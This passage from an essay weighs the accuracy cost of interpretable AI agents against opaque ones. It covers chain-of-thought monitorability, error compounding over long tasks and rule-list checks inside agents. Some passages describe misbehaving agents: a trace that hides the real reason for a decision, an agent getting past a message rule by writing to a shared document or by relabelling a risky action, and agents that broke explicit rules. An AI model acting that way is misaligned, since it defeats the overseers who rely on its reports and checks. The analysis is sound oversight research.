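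For simulated robots, the language model wrote formulas for useful quantities, such as body posture and the difference between the legs. A separate search then found weights for a linear model that turned these quantities into forces at the joints. This model scored 3,959 on HalfCheetah, less than half the score of Ringer and Tokic's network. Ahmed and colleagues compared it mostly with methods that plan ahead, which did much worse, so their comparison doesn't show this gap.

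The reward can also be a poor guide to what a policy achieves. The program for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, collected a reward of 473, most of it for keeping the robot upright, but the robot typically finished slightly behind where it started.

*Code to Control* describes its method as best suited to tasks where an agent can react to the current situation without much planning. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on puzzles that seem to need more planning, such as Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi. A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a complete Python policy for each of 16 one-player text games, revising it about 89 times on average. The table compares these programs with language models that chose every move themselves.

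| Player | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Python programs | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs had the highest average score, but GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning beat them on five games, lost on three, and tied on eight. The programs won their three mostly by large margins. On a peg-jumping puzzle, the program scored 1.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.43, partly because 22% of GPT-5.2's moves broke the rules. But on a game about learning which of several options gives the highest reward, GPT-5.2 scored 1.0 and the program only 0.46. GPT-5.2 played each game just five times in this setting, so small differences mean little.

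The language models in the comparison were also general-purpose, not trained specifically for these games. A deep network trained on one of the puzzles might beat both the programs and the language models. Still, the experiment shows that a readable program can outperform the opaque model that wrote it.

Reading a program's code can reveal assumptions that aren't visible in its score. The Minesweeper program first works out which squares must be safe, then guesses the square with the lowest estimated risk. When no revealed number gives information about a square, the program estimates the risk by assuming the board has 10 mines. That is reasonable for a common board size, but it would distort the guesses on a board with 20 mines. Someone reading the code could find and correct the number in a minute.

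Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues did not test complete programs on two-player games, which they consider much harder because a good player has to think about the opponent's plans. For games such as chess, they kept the language model as the player and used a program only to reject illegal moves. This makes the check for illegal moves readable, but not the choice of strategy.

Results on smaller tests are mixed. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that an evolved program earned an average reward of 143.6 on LunarLander, against 214 for a deep network trained with a similar amount of play, but landed successfully 70% of the time, against the network's 60%. Whether readability reduced performance here depends on which measure the user cares about. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, found that programs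 and deep networks performed comparably on two control problems.

### The cost of written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent's tasks are too varied for a short program to handle, this written reasoning may be the only part of the agent that people can read.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two things that make a trace informative, legibility and coverage. A trace is legible if a person can follow the reasoning, and it has high coverage if it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. If an agent booking a flight writes "I compared the options and chose flight A", its trace is legible but has low coverage. "Flight B is cheaper, but it lands after the meeting starts, so I chose flight A" is legible and has high coverage. Emmons and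 colleagues used a language model as the grader and found that several leading models scored highly on difficult problems.

Writing out reasoning often improves performance, but producing the extra text takes more computation. In the text games, GPT-5.2 scored 0.844 with extended reasoning and 0.635 without it. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues spent about $640 on the two versions of GPT-5.2, or roughly $2.70 per game, while the finished Python programs cost almost nothing to run. In the Atari experiments, a language model took 1.29 seconds to choose each action, and a program took about 11 millionths of a second.

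A developer may also have to choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reaches the same score by reasoning at greater length. The longer trace may be more informative, because the smaller model has to write down steps that the larger one can do internally. The cost of choosing the smaller model is then roughly

$$\text{cost factor} = \frac{N_{\text{small}} \times T_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{large}} \times T_{\text{large}}}$$

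where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens it writes. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters might solve a problem in 500 tokens, while a model with 40 billion needs 10,000. The smaller model would use twice as much computation, and its trace would be 20 times as long. If it couldn't match the larger model at any length, the developer would also lose performance.

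These numbers are invented, and real factors would vary with the task and the two models. The formula also leaves out the time someone spends reading the longer trace and any delay while the agent writes it. Developers would also lose efficiency if they rejected a more efficient design because its reasoning was harder to read. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training or model design could make traces less readable, but their measures don't show how much developers would have to give up to prevent this.

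A readable trace is a weaker form of interpretability than a readable model. A decision tree's questions fully determine its action, but a trace may omit what caused the answer. For example, a language model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's address, yet write a complete argument based on income. That argument could score well on legibility and coverage, because a person could follow it to the same decision. Emmons and colleagues accordingly say that their measures cannot replace tests of models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

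### Longer tasks outside games

There is very little evidence on agents that do long real-world tasks, such as building software or running a research project. The experiments with trees and programs all use games or simulations with a fixed set of actions and an automatic score. Some of these tasks last thousands of steps, but the steps are repetitive. A program that plays Flappy Bird for 20,000 steps makes the same kind of decision each time, while a software agent may have to read a specification, design a database and find the cause of a failed test.

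These studies also don't compare a readable agent with an equally well-developed opaque one on such work. Highly legible written reasoning on difficult benchmark questions doesn't show how informative a trace remains after days of work, or how much extra computation would be needed to keep it informative.

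## What do these factors suggest for agentic and open-ended tasks?

We lack direct comparisons of readable and opaque agents on long real-world tasks, so any prediction has to extrapolate from the effects of noise, feature structure, sample size and data type. Based on these factors, a fully readable agent would probably do far worse than an opaque one at repairing software or operating a computer. But some decisions within such work resemble predicting a loan default, and a readable component might make those almost as well as an opaque one.

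### Six jobs

The table applies the four factors to six jobs. The ratings are judgements, and only the triage rating has direct supporting evidence, which comes from the clinical benchmarks.

| Job | Noise | Feature structure | Available data | Data type | Predicted gap for a fully readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software fault | Low, if the tests are good | Many interactions between distant lines | Vast | Text | Very large |
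| Proving a theorem | Almost none, if a program checks the proof | Long chains of dependent steps | Large, and the checker can label new attempts | Formal text | Very large |
| Operating a computer from screenshots | Low | Pixels that mean little alone | Large | Images | Very large |
| Forecasting an event | High | A few strong signals, once someone has found them | Few similar past events | Text, or a small table | Small with chosen columns, large if the model must read the news |
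| Choosing between research proposals | Unclear | Perhaps a few named criteria | Very little | Text | Unknown |
| Triaging patients | Moderate to high | Meaningful columns, few strong interactions | Many patients, fewer deaths or emergencies | Mostly tables | About zero to two points of AUC |

Software outcomes are noisier than they look. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, describes an audit of results on *SWE-bench*, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in open-source programs. For 33% of the fixes counted as successful, the fault report or its comments contained the solution, and another 31% passed only because the tests were weak. Excluding both groups cut one leading system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Better tests would remove the label error that weak tests cause, and this error gives no reason to expect a simple model to do well.

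Opaque agents already operate computers fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. A readable policy working from raw screenshots would have the same trouble as a rule list over pixels. The policy might do much better if another program first listed the buttons and text fields, as most of the readable Atari policies received lists of objects.

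The expected accuracy gap in forecasting also depends on who prepares the inputs. To forecast whether a government will fall before June, an analyst could make a table of the size of its majority, the months until the next election and the latest polls. That table would resemble the Fragile Families data, where a very simple regression came close to the best entry. But someone has to read the news to choose and fill those columns, and a fully readable model can't do that.

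Triage is the most familiar case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that most high-stakes predictions about people already rely on regression with a few handcrafted features.

### Why a fully readable agent would probably lose a lot

For code, proofs and screens, all four factors favour an opaque model. The inputs are raw, and the meaning of each part depends on many other parts. For example, a line that multiplies price by quantity is correct in one program but wrong in another where an earlier function has already multiplied them. An interpretable model would need to represent a very large number of such dependencies.

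These tasks also supply unusually good training data. For example, a program can check an agent's proof at almost no cost and with almost no error, and the developer can then train on the result and generate another attempt. A flexible model therefore gets as many examples as the developer can afford, with very little noise to overfit or to obscure its advantage over an interpretable model.

The small, fixed penalty that Guide Labs found doesn't contradict this argument, because only the last step of its model is readable. The Python programs that beat language models at puzzles are a more serious objection. But those puzzles had fixed rules and a short description of each situation, while a software agent may face an unfamiliar codebase every day.

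Losing interpretability may matter less where people can check the finished product. A mathematician who has a verified proof doesn't need to know how the model found it, and a programmer can read a ten-line fix even if the search for it was opaque. But checking the product doesn't prevent harm along the way, such as the agent deleting a database while looking for the bug.

### Open-ended does not mean noisy

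*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence doesn't support the argument that verifiable tasks are noise-free and open-ended tasks are noisy, and that simple models would therefore lose little accuracy on open-ended tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computation. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The team's summary in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them based on low-quality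 or synthetic data. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day.

These failures don't look like outcome noise, since human researchers had made progress on the same questions. A readable agent might perform almost as well as an opaque one here, but only because both would fail. The gap could widen quickly once opaque agents improved.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work. The team also acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in the debate over rapid AI progress. But its result fits with a separate test of everyday work at the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the group expects of employees.

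Models do much better at open-ended research when they get clear feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to design more. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models could choose their own methods, but every run ended in a measurable score, so the outcomes were verifiable. The factors would therefore predict that an interpretable model would do much worse than an opaque one on *TasteVal*, even though nobody could list the possible experiments in advance.

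### Small losses over many steps

Suppose an opaque agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a readable one 98%. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, an agent with accuracy p per step completes t steps with probability p<sup>t</sup>. Over 100 steps, the opaque agent succeeds 37% of the time and the readable one 13%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

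$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The opaque agent can take about 69 steps before its success rate falls to 50%, and the readable one about 34. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) cites the same compounding as one reason agents that are reliable on short tasks can fail almost every time on long ones.

However, the steps of a real task are not independent. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best one in that experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect. In a model that doesn't reason first, a component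 that causes a few extra errors early on could do more damage than the formula predicts.

Checking works in the other direction. Suppose a check after each step catches a share c of the mistakes, never rejects correct work, and gives the agent one more try with the same chance of success. The success rate per step becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

| Mistakes caught | Opaque agent, 100 steps | Readable agent, 100 steps | Gap |
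|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 points |
| 50% | 60.3% | 35.9% | 24.4 points |
| 90% | 89.7% | 79.0% | 10.7 points |
| 99% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 3.8 points |

A check that catches half the mistakes helps both agents a great deal but leaves the gap between them about as wide. The check has to catch nearly all the mistakes to narrow the gap, and agents checking their own work usually catch far fewer. *The Horizon Gap* cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5, the weakest of three models, corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while the strongest corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes.

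Outside checks are more reliable, and some agent designs rely on them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) splits a long task into stages and audits each one separately, so the part of the system that does the work doesn't also decide when it is finished. This approach suits code and formal proofs, because tests and proof checkers catch many mistakes. But an interpretable agent would probably lose the most accuracy per step on those tasks, so checking could make up for only part of the loss. In open-ended work, the loss per step might be smaller, but there is often no good check to keep it from accumulating.

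### Readable components inside an opaque agent

A developer who chooses the steps well can make a few of them readable without lowering the success rate much, even if each is slightly less accurate. In the 100-step example without checks, using the readable model throughout lowers the success rate by 23 points. Using it for only two steps lowers the rate from 36.6% to 35.9%, and using it for ten lowers it to 33.1%.

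The best candidates for interpretable models are decisions that have serious consequences and depend on a few meaningful facts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A short rule list could have checked those two actions before the agent took them, and the other 96 could have been left to an opaque model. The rules might block any message whose recipient doesn't appear in the user's request, and ask for confirmation before any change that the agent can't undo.

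Decisions about whether to continue are also promising. Their outcomes are noisy because no one can be sure whether another day of experiments will help. Some of the useful facts are already numbers with a plain meaning, such as the share of the budget spent, the hours left and the number of failed attempts. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline. They also broke explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. A rule that rejected papers over the page limit would not have reduced accuracy, and another rule could have sent an agent back to work while it still had money and time.

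Such rules would not have given the agents the judgement they lacked. An agent can spend the rest of its budget on a poor idea. To decide which direction to spend the budget on, an interpretable component would need an input such as "chance that this result is sound", which an opaque model would have to supply. The component would then have the same weaknesses as a concept bottleneck, including leakage.

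The opaque part of the agent also controls what reaches the readable component. If the rule list covers only messages, the agent could put the same text in a shared document. It could also mistakenly or deliberately describe a risky action in terms that the rules allow. A readable component is therefore most useful when it gets its facts from a source the agent can't alter, such as a billing system or a log of file changes.

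### What disagreement between experts means

A readable component might also take over the choice between research proposals, if noise really does limit how well anyone can make it. The best data on this question come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. A model scores a point when it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The estimated human score is 77%. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing.

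Baig and colleagues collected the preferences by having a language model write 135 proposals and asking ten researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. In the initial ratings, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. This rose to 68% for ratings they gave with strong confidence after the discussion. The benchmark keeps only those confident ratings, and only pairs that the researcher scored at least two points apart. The 77% was therefore measured on the clearest cases rather than on typical choices between proposals.

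A simple judge would lose little real accuracy only if the remaining disagreement came from noise in outcomes rather than errors in labels. But the benchmark records which proposal someone preferred, not which project turned out better, so it contains no outcomes in the usual sense. Luck surely affects how research turns out, but it can't explain why two people disagree about the same proposal.

The recorded discussions give some idea of what does. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

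| Cause of disagreement | Share | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Label error |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Label error |
| One didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Label error |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | An unclear question |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Uncertainty that evidence might settle |
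| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | No single right answer |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

About a third of the disagreements came from mistakes that more care could fix. The discussions probably fixed some of them, because agreement among confident researchers rose from 59% to 68%, while averaging two partners' earlier scores didn't raise it. Researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal (90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them), and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

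A rough calculation shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose two researchers each pick the truly better proposal with probability a, independently of one another. They agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This equals 0.77 when a is about 0.87, so roughly 13% of the labels would be wrong. If a readable judge then scored five points below an opaque one, the true gap would be nearly seven points. The real labels are probably somewhat better, because they came from confident researchers and the comparison ratings may not have. The calculation also assumes that one proposal is truly better, which is doubtful when researchers differ over what they value.

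Differences in values also strengthen the case for a readable judge, because a funder who cares more about novelty than tractability can see the weight the model gives each and change it. Baig and colleagues provide a hint that such a model could also be accurate. They asked five language models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The novelty scores correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, compared with 0.07 to 0.23 for importance. Yet the models' own choices matched their importance scores closely and had little relation to their novelty scores.

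If the novelty scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.4 means that always choosing the more novel proposal would match the researchers about 67% of the time. That is above Fable 5's 60%, but the random error on 92 pairs is about five points, and the correlations come from those same pairs, so a fair test would need new proposals. Only the last step of the resulting model would be readable, because an opaque model would still have to read each proposal and score its novelty.

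### Testing the predictions

All four factors come from experiments on fixed datasets with a single target. An agent partly chooses its own inputs, which could undermine the argument that simple models lose little accuracy when the data are noisy. Suppose even the best possible triage model using only age, pulse and blood pressure would be wrong about one patient in five. An interpretable model might come close to that limit. An agent that can order a blood test might reduce the unavoidable error to one in twenty, and an opaque agent might be better at choosing which test to order. The accuracy gap would then come from the choice of information, and a comparison using only the original inputs would miss it.

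The other difficulty is that a rule fitted to an agent's past runs may soon be applied to situations that were rare in those runs, as can happen with a tree that copies a network on cart-pole. Even ordinary prediction tools can do badly in new settings. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a sepsis-prediction tool, sold by the health-records company Epic, that did far worse in hospitals than in internal validation. It is hard to say whether readable or opaque components would lose more accuracy in new situations. A person can more easily spot a bad rule in a readable component, but a flexible model may have learned from a wider range of cases.

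Each prediction in the table of jobs would fail under some observable result.

| Job | Would support the prediction | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software fault | Readable systems repair only narrow kinds of fault | A readable system matches opaque agents on new codebases, with experts checking the repairs |
| Proving a theorem | Readable search rules fall further behind as opaque provers train on more checked proofs | Readable rules prove as many new theorems with the same computation |
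| Operating a computer | Most of the loss disappears when both agents receive a list of screen elements | The loss stays as large, so reading pixels was not the main problem |
| Forecasting an event | An additive model nearly matches an opaque one on the same columns, for events after both were fixed | The opaque model keeps a wide lead on the same columns |
| Choosing between proposals | The gap stays small when the measure is how finished projects turned out | The gap widens as raters get more time, so label error had hidden it |
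| Triaging patients | The gap stays within two points at other hospitals and in later years | The gap widens there, or when an agent may choose the tests |

The natural way to test a readable component is to replace one decision in an opaque agent with a rule list, change nothing else, and run both versions on the same tasks. If each version succeeds about half the time, it takes about 800 runs of each to distinguish a five-point difference from chance. At thousands of dollars per run, as in the six-day research tests, the experiment would cost millions.

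Longer, messier tests can help developers choose which of an agent's decisions to make readable. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes one in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, which involves many steps besides writing code. A handful of such runs is too few to measure an accuracy loss of a few points, but developers could use the logs to see which decisions went wrong and what information the agent had at the time. Once they have chosen which decisions to make readable, they could measure the loss on tasks that are cheaper to run and contain the same decisions.
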